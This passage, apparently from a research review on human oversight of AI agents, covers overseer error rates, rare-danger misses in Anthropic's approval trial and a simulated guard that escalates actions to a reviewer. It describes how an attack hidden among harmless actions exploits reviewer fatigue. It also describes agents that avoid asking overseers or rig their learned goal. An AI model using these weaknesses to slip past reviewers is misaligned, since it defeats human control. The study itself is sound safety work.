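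The researchers then searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels and corrected them in 20 minutes. The retrained blocker let through one twentieth as many deaths, so human errors had mattered a great deal even in this simple game.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing the software for catastrophes without blocking them. The number of catastrophes fell but never reached zero. In Pong, the software kept forgetting how bad the forbidden zone was and had to enter it again to relearn. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. The blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

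They estimate the human time needed with a simple formula:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained software attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames. Once it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with software that attempted them this rarely, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Watching all the frames needed to explore the harder game Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year. Training a blocker this way therefore takes more human time when the system is safer, unless people can find or create catastrophes deliberately, as in Taylor's scheme for learning from simulated ones.

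Saunders and colleagues suggest that the person could take breaks while the software is in familiar territory and return before it enters a new area, such as a new room in Montezuma's Revenge. But the rule that decides when to call the person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, and Plaut and colleagues require the same of their detector. Where delay does no harm, the system could block every action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and let the person judge it later.

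## How difficulty, fatigue and rarity change the answers

Most guarantees for learners that ask for help assume the human's answer is right, or at least safe to copy. But real overseers make mistakes, as the mislabeled frames in the Atari experiments showed.

A learner can allow for a steady rate of error. This is harder when people answer some kinds of question much worse than others, because the rule for selecting questions may then favor the ones people answer worst.

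### How often people contradict themselves

A simple way to measure errors is to ask someone the same question twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published surveys in which people chose between two options, such as political candidates, immigrants or housing developments. After five questions, they repeated the first one with the two options swapped left to right. People chose the same option 77% of the time on average, with individual surveys ranging from 73% to 81%. Random clicking would give 50%. None of the 9,472 respondents across all the team's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

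To convert agreement into an error rate, suppose that everyone truly prefers one option and picks the other with probability τ. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

If people agree with themselves 75% of the time, about 15% of their answers are wrong.

People answered simpler questions more consistently. In a survey they took twice, about a week apart, they chose the same candidate 79.5% of the time but gave the same answers to ordinary questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time. The ordinary questions leave out the tradeoffs people must make when choosing between whole candidates.

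Under the logistic formula, people choose the worse response only 0.7% of the time when the better one leads by 5 points, whereas with a steady 15% error rate they would choose it 15% of the time however large the lead was. Christiano and colleagues assumed something in between, with 5% wrong answers to obvious questions. If a steady 15% did apply to severe hazards, a single answer would not be reliable enough. Taking the majority answer from three people would reduce the error to 6%, but only if their mistakes were independent, and it would use three times as much of the query budget.

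### Whether difficult questions get worse answers

Rules that aim for choice balance favor evenly matched options, which are presumably the hardest to choose between. In *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested whether statistically efficient questions are also harder to answer. They ran 44 experiments on two types of product, varying the number of features and how much the products differed. People answered less consistently as the questions became more efficient, regardless of the number of features and even after the researchers allowed for differences in taste.

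One likely reason is that efficient questions involve more tradeoffs. When a conjoint design treats all choices as equally likely, as many do, the most efficient questions compare products that differ on many features at once.

A more efficient design can lose its advantage if it makes the overseer's answers less consistent. When the overseer is about equally likely to give either answer, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of the overseer's reliability factor, the number from the first section that multiplies every difference in score. If a new design would be 50% more efficient at the same reliability but lowers the factor by 20%, it yields 1.5 × 0.8² = 0.96 times as much information as the old one.

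Clayton and colleagues found much less evidence that the question affects how consistently people answer. They checked whether people agreed with themselves less often when the two options were similar, when the wording was complex, or when a candidate's positions clashed with their party. None of these had a systematic effect, except in artificially extreme cases. In another experiment, two separate samples chose between the same 48 pairs of news articles. If some pairs were harder than others, both samples should have been inconsistent about the same ones. But the correlation between the samples' inconsistency across pairs was only 0.23, which could easily be chance. Across types of respondent, the correlation was 0.85, so consistency clearly depended on who answered. Younger, male and nonwhite respondents were often less consistent.

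However, one sample had only about 50 respondents per pair and the other about 100, so a typical difference of three percentage points between pairs would have been hard to detect. Balanced options can also be very different from each other. For example, some buyers will find an expensive phone with an excellent camera almost exactly as attractive as a cheap phone with a poor one. The eight surveys also combined features at random, so their questions may rarely have been as demanding as the most efficient ones that Louviere and colleagues designed.

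Whether a selection rule should avoid hard questions depends on how much worse the answers to them are. The table gives the expected information gain from a yes-or-no question when the overseer answers wrongly at a known rate.

| Learner's odds before asking | Wrong answers | Information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-50 | 5% | 0.71 bits |
| 50-50 | 15% | 0.39 bits |
| 50-50 | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| 80-20 | 5% | 0.49 bits |

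If people get 5% of 80-20 questions wrong, a 50-50 question is better only if they get less than about 11% of 50-50 questions wrong. A penalty for difficulty changes which question is best only if the penalty is large.

The learner may be uncertain about a question that the overseer can answer easily, such as whether a company allows deleting old backups. These are the best questions to ask, and a rule based on expected information gain can find them.

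### Long surveys

Survey researchers worry that tired respondents will take shortcuts, such as always choosing the option on the left. In *Beyond the breaking point?*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) added filler features to choices between Senate candidates or between hotel rooms. The main results were generally stable, and shortcuts became only modestly more common when people saw many features.

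Companion experiments tested how answers changed over a long survey. About 6,500 people recruited online each saw 30 pairs of presidential candidates, several times as many pairs as in a typical survey, and chose one candidate from each pair. The table shows how many percentage points each of two features changed a candidate's chance of being chosen, among the larger of the two groups of respondents.

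| Feature | First question | Second question | Thirtieth question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |

Most of the decline came between the first question and the second, which is too early for fatigue. Clayton and colleagues show that wrong answers shrink effects like these to 1 − 2τ times their true size, where τ is the share of answers that are wrong. If 15% of answers to the second question were wrong, the later declines imply that between 16% and 18% of answers to the thirtieth question were wrong.

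Thirty questions about presidential candidates are still an easy test. The subject was familiar, and most respondents had experience with surveys. By comparison, the contractors who trained Christiano and colleagues' software judged hundreds or thousands of pairs.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial that was closer to an overseer's job. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in which Claude Code asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The trial changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no harm.

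Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic was also justifying its plan to make the classifier the default in place of most permission prompts. Real users might well catch more than 13.6%, but they would have to catch far more to match the classifier.

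Anthropic's records of real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if that share of commands were fine. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully than permission prompts, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

Many users had also stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written rules that let practically any command run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission checks.

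In the trial, the classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. Testers refused six of these (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. People seem to have had the most trouble with the commands that the classifier also missed, where a second check is most useful.

### Why the survey results and the trial can both be right

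The surveys measured average preferences, while the trial measured whether people noticed one rare danger. If a fifth of survey respondents stop reading and click at random, an effect of 25 percentage points shrinks to 20, and the researchers still learn which features people like. But if a fifth of reviewers stop reading and approve everything, every danger sent to those reviewers gets through.

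Reviewers who stop paying attention and always click "approve" still make the right decision almost every time, so their record looks just like a careful reviewer's until a dangerous command arrives. This differs from inattention in surveys, where designers randomize the options, so respondents who always click on the left add noise that tends to average out.

Fatigue may not explain all of the drop from 17% to 5%. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A break would help with fatigue but wouldn't change that expectation. Testers who worked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the dangerous command appeared.

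### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists who study visual search call this kind of expectation the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays. They missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of images contained a target as when 50% did (described in Chen and Howe, 2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether the effect also occurs among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session.

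| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed at work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The comparison isn't perfect, because the setting changed along with the share of cancers. But the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful when they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

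The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This suggests that people adjust to how often they see each type of danger, as well as to how often they see any danger.

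When a problem is rare, most suspicious cases are harmless, so becoming more reluctant to report it is sensible if misses and false alarms are about equally bad, but not if a miss is catastrophic. Overseers tend to become more reluctant in both situations, which is the same mistake a selection rule makes when it treats all errors as equally bad.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. According to Chen and Howe, correction helps only in easier searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and mainly blame drifting attention.

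Most attempted remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before responding and live feedback about which parts of an image people haven't looked at. Having two people check each image has had mixed results. These failures give little reason to expect much from an approval window that makes people wait three seconds or click twice, although reading a command is different from searching an X-ray.

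### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each question makes the next answer worse, asking more questions can let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this for a guard program that decides which of an AI agent's actions go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaching 50% at review 50 and its minimum of 20% at review 65.

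Turan applied this curve to 125 hand-labeled actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and the guard escalated every action above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action gets through if the guard doesn't escalate it or the reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold means the guard misses fewer dangerous actions but the reviewer approves more of them.

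| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all actions are escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating every action lets through about a third more danger than escalating 64% of them. Even the best setting lets through 42% of the danger, partly because the guard was poor at scoring these difficult cases.

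An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the simulated guard escalated 88% of harmless actions, an attack hidden among 50 of them had a 40% chance of success. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, it succeeded around 80% of the time at either escalation rate.

All of these results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to human data, and he describes them as a reason to run a human study. The evidence from people doesn't match the curve well. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, not the 100% the curve assumes. In the long surveys, answers were nearly as good at the thirtieth question as at the second. If reliability didn't fall at all, escalating more actions would never let more dangerous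 ones through. The curve also leaves out rest, so in the model a reviewer who comes back the next morning is as unreliable as the night before.

Turan's main point requires only the weaker assumption that harmless questions use up some of the attention overseers need for dangerous ones. Anthropic's trial supports this assumption, whether the cause is fatigue or expectation.

Even rested reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one marked 45 actions as safe, and the pragmatic one marked 87. People might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a refusal that looks like a mistake may sometimes reflect the reviewer's lower tolerance for risk.

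Others expect the problem to get worse as AI agents do more. The failures examined in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) include oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills it requires, because people get less practice doing the work themselves. They add that developers may train later systems on feedback from these weakened overseers. For instance, a system that took the testers' answers at face value would learn that people approve of clearly dangerous commands 86% of the time.

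### Sending fewer prompts to the reviewer

Suppose an agent produces 500 prompts in a session, and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, the average chance of catching this one is

(50 × 17% + 450 × 5%) / 500 = 6.2%

Suppose a filter passes only 20 prompts to the reviewer and has an 89% chance of including the dangerous one. The reviewer sees all 20 while still fresh and has a 17% chance of catching the dangerous prompt if it is among them, so the overall chance of catching it is 0.89 × 17%, or about 15%.

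| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the danger |
| --- | --- |
| The reviewer judges all 500 prompts | 6% |
| The reviewer judges the 20 prompts that the filter selects | 15% |
| The filter blocks the 20 prompts without asking | 89% |

The filter more than doubles the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous prompt, even though it sometimes removes one. The 15% figure may be too low, because one prompt in 20 is dangerous after filtering, up from one in 500, and people notice dangers more often when they are common.

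The reviewer still approves most of the dangerous commands the filter finds. Blocking all 20 commands would be far safer, but it would also stop 19 harmless ones. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

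The overseer's reliability also changes what a question is worth. In the first section, asking about a risky deletion command saved $10,000 on average because the overseer would reliably notice the problem. At the trial's average detection rate, it saves $1,360, and after 50 prompts about $500. A selection rule that assumes perfect answers therefore overestimates the value of such checks by a factor of 7 to 20. The rule should ask about the riskiest actions early, and block some of them if no fresh overseer is available.

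### Planting test cases

Nobody can calculate an overseer's catch rate from ordinary work without knowing which dangers the overseer missed. One way to measure it is to plant cases with known answers, as Anthropic did with its altered prompts. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant mammograms to check quality.

Airports already do something similar. Their software projects images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-rays of real bags and records whether the security officer responds. Many countries require this. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they miss too many of the images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the projected images.

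That figure may overstate how well officers find real weapons, because some of the images look fake and officers may recognize them as tests. When 51 officers rated a sample, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They saw these problems in 65% of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat projected onto a bag. Planted commands for an AI overseer would also have to fit the task the agent was working on, so that the overseer couldn't easily recognize them as tests.

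Test cases also use part of the query budget. If an overseer answers ten questions a day and one of them is a test, it takes 50 days to measure a catch rate of 70% to within about 13 percentage points. Measuring separate rates for deletions, data leaks and payments to the same precision would take three times as long.

A learner that knows the overseer's catch rate can judge how far to trust an approval. Suppose a command has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the overseer never rejects safe commands. If the overseer catches 90% of dangerous commands, an approval lowers the chance of danger to 1.1%. If the overseer catches 13.6%, an approval lowers it only to 8.8%, so the learner should still treat the command as risky.

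Planted cases can also make people better at finding real ones. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among shapes that resembled an L. The T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 planted trials, each followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary ones made students more likely to find the T in the ordinary trials, without increasing false alarms. Further tests suggested that the planted trials worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

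Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. For the same total workload, they compared having two people check every image with having one person check every image mixed in with many planted cases. The planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. An overseer trying to prevent catastrophes could still reasonably accept more false alarms to get fewer misses.

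Measuring overseers is in tension with improving them. Evans and colleagues added their cases slowly so that cancer would remain rare and the radiologists would behave as usual. A company that plants a danger in every tenth prompt will probably make its reviewers more alert, so the catch rate it measures will apply only while it keeps planting dangers.

The improvement is also limited to the kinds of danger in the tests. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for two targets, a T and an O. When every planted case contained the same target, students improved only at finding that one. A company that plants only deletion commands won't learn whether its reviewers would notice a leaked password, and shouldn't expect them to get better at noticing one.

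## Question order and the bias from adaptive questioning

Planted test cases work by changing how overseers answer later questions, but the usual argument assumes that earlier questions have no such effect. This assumption can fail because people may judge the same item differently depending on what came before it. It can also fail even if their judgments are stable, because when a learner uses each answer to choose its next question, chance errors in early answers affect which questions come later.

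### Four ways that order changes people's answers

An overseer who has already judged 20 commands may judge the next one differently for several reasons:

- *Learning.* People answer less randomly once they understand the task and have worked out what they want.
- *Anchoring.* The first examples set a standard, and later judgments stay close to it.
- *Position.* People favor an option because of where it appears within the question, such as first or on the left.
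- *Contrast.* An item seems better right after a worse one, and worse right after a better one.

Learning only changes the amount of noise, but the other three effects bias answers in a particular direction, so collecting more answers in the same order doesn't average out the bias.

The evidence on learning is mixed. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed people about high-speed internet service. People who answered by mail were consistent throughout, while the quality of online answers declined. Hess, Hensher and Daly found no clear decline in reliability in any dataset they examined. In the long surveys about presidential candidates, party and education had their largest effects on the first question, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if people began by answering at random. If learning does occur, it affects adaptive rules most,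 because they use the early answers to choose all the later questions.

Researchers sometimes add a practice question because early answers are noisy, but *Learning how to choose* warns that the question may become an anchor and affect how much people later seem willing to pay. Other kinds of question can also create anchors. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* finds order effects from attitude questions that people answered before they valued climate policies.

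For example, suppose an overseer would normally let a system issue refunds of up to $100, but their limit moves a fifth of the way toward the first amount they see. A first example of $500 would raise the limit to $180, and one of $20 would lower it to $84. If every overseer starts with the same example, they all make the same error, so asking more overseers doesn't reduce it.

Survey researchers have long documented position effects. According to *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, Payne found in 1951 that, compared with an answer near the middle of a list, people chose the same answer about six percentage points more often when it was near the top and two points more often when it was near the bottom. Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, in *Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, had people taste two to five wines in sequence and found a large advantage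 for early ones. In paired comparisons, Clayton and colleagues repeated questions with the two options swapped, and people contradicted themselves 23% of the time. Someone who always clicked on the left would contradict themselves every time, so at most 23% of respondents can have done this.

Selection rules that favor near-ties tend to pick the questions where the order of the responses matters most. If the first of two equally good responses wins 56% of the time, being shown first adds about a quarter of a point to its score in the logistic formula. If a response already leads by 5 points, that quarter point raises its chance of being chosen only from 99.3% to 99.5%. A learner that always shows its current favorite first would therefore tend to confirm its own guesses about near-ties.

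### Contrast with the previous item

In *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states*, Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues (2019) tested for contrast with 1,197 people in Spain. Each person valued three health states by trading length of life against health. Someone who finds 20 years in a health state as good as 12 years in full health gives that state a value of 12/20, or 0.6. The researchers varied the order, so that the same state came first for some people and after a better or worse state for others. People valued a state lower after a better one and higher after a worse one.

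The researchers suggest that contrast is only part of the reason, and that people are also unsure of their own values but want to be consistent. Suppose someone could value state X anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 and a slightly worse state Y anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If they value X first and settle on 0.52, they have to put Y at 0.51 or below. This lowers their average answer for Y from 0.50 to 0.48, even though their opinion of Y hasn't changed.

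Random order doesn't remove this effect, because the best state can only follow worse ones. Suppose following a worse state adds 0.03 and following a better one subtracts 0.03. With three states in random order, the best state is then 0.02 too high on average, the worst is 0.02 too low, and the errors for the middle state cancel out.

Other experiments found that the preceding questions matter. *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* (Day and Pinto Prades, 2010) showed that people's choices depend on the particular order of the tasks, not just on how many they have already done. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) tested for both effects in choices about tap water quality and found robust evidence that order matters. Showing people the choices in advance changed the pattern but didn't eliminate it.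 *Independent, not irrelevant* (Banavar and Bornstein, 2023) reports that the order of trials systematically biases researchers' estimates of people's traits from their choices.

An adaptive rule can make contrast effects worse by approaching a limit from one side. Suppose an overseer would refuse purchases above $500, but a purchase seems $50 smaller after a larger one and $50 larger after a smaller one. A learner that works down from $1,000 would estimate the limit at $550, and one that works up from zero would estimate it at $450.

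Testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, even though contrast should make a dangerous command stand out after a long run of harmless ones. Fatigue or expectation must have outweighed any contrast effect.

### How a chance error steers later questions

The second problem would remain even if overseers immediately forgot each question. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) examines it in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, which asks people to rate their preference between products that seem nearly equal in value.

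For example, suppose a buyer values a handle on a laptop bag at $30 and a mesh pocket at $20. The learner first asks how much more the buyer values the handle than the pocket, and the answer is equally likely to be $20 too high or $20 too low. It then asks what one of the features is worth by itself. It chooses the feature that looks less valuable, because that one seems closest in value to having neither. For simplicity, the buyer answers this second question correctly.

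| | First answer $20 too high | First answer $20 too low | Average | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle's apparent lead | $30 | −$10 | $10 | $10 |
| Feature in the second question | Pocket | Handle | | |
| Estimated value of the handle | $50 | $30 | $40 | $30 |
| Estimated value of the pocket | $20 | $40 | $30 | $20 |

Both estimates are $10 too high on average, although the buyer's errors average zero. This happens because the learner corrects its estimate for the feature that looks small and leaves the error in its estimate for the one that looks large. If it had always asked about the pocket, its estimates for the handle would have been $50 and $10, which average to the correct $30.

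Hauser and Toubia call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, the pair that looks most evenly matched tends to be one where errors have hidden part of the difference. Hauser and Toubia prove that with two features, the method overestimates both partworths, and the smaller one has the larger percentage error. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004) shows that the average error is the same number of dollars for each.

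They then simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes who each answered 20 questions about ten features. The estimates were 18% too high for the least valued feature and 12% too high for the most valued one. When the researchers kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared, which supports their explanation.

In real data on laptop bags, partworths averaged 42% higher among 80 people who answered adaptive questions than among 88 who answered fixed ones. The estimated value of a handle was $28 with adaptive questions and $16 with fixed ones, a difference that could change whether a company adds a $20 handle. But the two groups were different people, and the gaps were much larger than in the simulation, so the winner's curse probably explains only part of them. Answers to the adaptive questions also had 16% more error.

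Adaptive questioning may cause less bias when overseers choose between two responses than when they give ratings. When Hauser and Toubia simulated polyhedral questions that asked only for a choice, they found no significant difference in bias from fixed questions. Even the bias in the ratings would have little effect on a ranking of hazards. It understated the most valued feature by about 5% relative to the least valued one, whereas guesses about the severity of a rare disaster could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

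### What using every answer can fix

*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* argues that this bias stops mattering for estimation if researchers follow the likelihood principle. According to this principle, everything the data reveal about the unknown weights w is in the likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible w. For two questions, where the learner chooses the second after seeing the first answer, the likelihood is

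P(answer 1 | w) × Q(question 2 | answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, w)

The middle factor is the probability that the selection rule picks question 2. It depends on the first answer, which the learner already has, but not directly on w, so it multiplies the likelihood of every w by the same number and doesn't change which weights fit best.

*Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (Danaf, Guevara and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to choices by people with different tastes. It shows that estimates approach the true values as the data grow if the first questions don't depend on the person's tastes and the learner uses all the answers. If the learner drops answers that influenced later questions, the middle factor no longer cancels, and the estimates can settle on the wrong values.

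Suppose two features are each worth between $0 and $60 to different people, with every value equally likely. The first question asks each person which feature they value more, and by how much. The second asks for the value of the feature they like less. The answers to the second question average $20, so a researcher who used only those would estimate the average value at $20. Adding each person's first answer to their second gives the value of the feature they like more, which averages $40. The average over both features is then $30, which is correct.

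In Hauser and Toubia's simulations with varied tastes, this kind of selection lowered the estimated population averages by 41%. Danaf and colleagues attribute this bias to the omission of some initial ratings, which had been used to help choose the questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two-feature example uses every answer and still overestimates both features. The guarantee applies when there is a lot of data, and the example has only two answers.

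A learner that treats its estimates as uncertain does better in that example. If it is told that the first answer is always off by $20 and the second is exact, it can infer from answers of $30 and $20 that the handle is worth either $30 or $70. Its prior beliefs about handles then determine how likely it considers each value. The estimate of $50 comes from ignoring the information about errors.

Using every answer also doesn't help if the formula for how overseers answer is wrong. The standard formula has no term for anchoring or contrast, so the learner would mistake the effects of either for real preferences. And the learner can't calculate the answers to questions it never asked.

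*A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models*, by Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, proposes a statistical correction for cases where keeping the full history isn't practical. An overseer's employer can avoid needing this correction by storing each answer with the order of the questions and the version of the selection rule that chose them.

### When a learner can choose the answer it gets

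Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Unlike the learners discussed so far, such an agent has a stake in the answers, and it may prefer questions whose answers will give it an easier goal.

Their simplest example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so succeeding at it gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine. What the child expects the parents to say determines whether asking is a way to learn or a way to choose:

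| What the child expects | Type of learning process | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

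A process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it will end up with on average. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control, so answers can reveal the goal but not change it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the flip, it can change the rule so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will change the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

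An agent may even give up reward to rig the process. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. Any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice under some relabeling of the goals.

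The agent may also choose not to ask. The researchers put the example on a small grid where each step subtracts 0.1 from the score and both parents will say doctor. Until the agent asks, it counts each career as half right, so it estimates that going straight for the banker's money scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would leave it with less than 1. It therefore takes the money without asking, even though it knows what the answer would be. Its true score is −0.1. A programming agent would have a similar incentive if it had to obey a refusal but could go ahead whenever it hadn't asked.

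This requires an agent that considers how answers will change its goal when it plans. There is less room for such planning when developers finish a reward model before training a language model on it than when they update both continually. But a system that decides when to consult its overseer already controls part of what the overseer can teach it.

To remedy this, Armstrong and colleagues define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour can easily rig the goal by writing the reward itself. It can't easily do this if the goal is to maximize what that person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. On the grid, they defined the right career as the one the mother would name if the agent went straight to her, and the agent no longer gained by avoiding the question.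 However, someone has to define and estimate what would have happened, which is much harder with real overseers than on a grid.

### Remedies and what they cost

Randomizing which response appears first takes no extra effort and turns position effects into noise. Giving each overseer different first examples does the same for anchoring. Question order is harder to randomize, because an adaptive rule chooses each question based on the last answer, and an agent at work needs approvals in the order its actions come up. A learner can still shuffle questions within a batch, but it then updates less often.

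Warm-up questions use part of the query budget and may anchor later answers. If an overseer answers ten questions a day and the first two are warm-ups, they use a fifth of the budget. People usually discard warm-up answers, but the learner must keep them if they influenced later questions. The simplest solution is to pick the warm-ups in advance and vary them between overseers.

Repeating questions in different contexts can reveal order effects, but measuring small ones takes many repeats. Suppose people agree with themselves 77% of the time early in a session and 72% late in it. Detecting this difference with any confidence would take roughly 600 repeats at each stage, or more than three years at one repeat a day, so it is practical only with many overseers.

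A fixed share of random queries protects against more of these problems. Let ε be this share, u(x) the probability of drawing case x at random and s(x) its probability under the selection rule. The overall probability of asking about x is

q(x) = (1 − ε) × s(x) + ε × u(x)

Because q(x) is at least ε × u(x), the importance-sampling weight u(x)/q(x) is at most 1/ε. If two of ten daily questions are random, no answer counts more than five times as much as it would under purely random sampling. The random questions also give the learner data that doesn't depend on its earlier mistakes.

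Asking some questions at random reduces learning only modestly. If a share ε of the questions is random, and a selected question teaches g times as much as a random one, the learner loses a share ε × (1 − 1/g) of what it could have learned. With two random questions in ten, the loss is 10% when selected questions are twice as informative, and it can't exceed 20%. In the studies where selection did no better than chance, the learner would lose nothing.

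Two random questions a day produce 200 answers in 100 days. If the learner is 99% sure of its predictions but right only 95% of the time, it will be wrong on about ten of the 200 instead of the expected two. But random questions will almost never include a very rare catastrophe. Drawing them from actions that could do irreversible harm would improve the odds. If 1,000 of the 100,000 daily decisions could do such harm, each becomes 100 times as likely to come up. The overseer should define this group by what the actions can do, because the learner's confidence may be misplaced. This sample doesn't measure errors across all decisions, so at least a few questions should still come from the full set.

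Finally, a separate program can choose the questions, so that the system under review can't avoid those it predicts will be answered against it. This program needs complete records of the system's actions, including those the system didn't flag. It may also have less information than the system about where the system is unsure, which would make some of its questions less informative. The system can still submit its own questions, as long as they don't replace the program's.

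Even a separate selector doesn't make the process uninfluenceable, because the system's actions still determine which decisions the selector can ask about. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Overseers who want to correct their selection rule after a near miss will have to accept some risk of rigging, or make the correction where the system can't influence it.

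## Comparisons, corrections, rules and hypothetical cases

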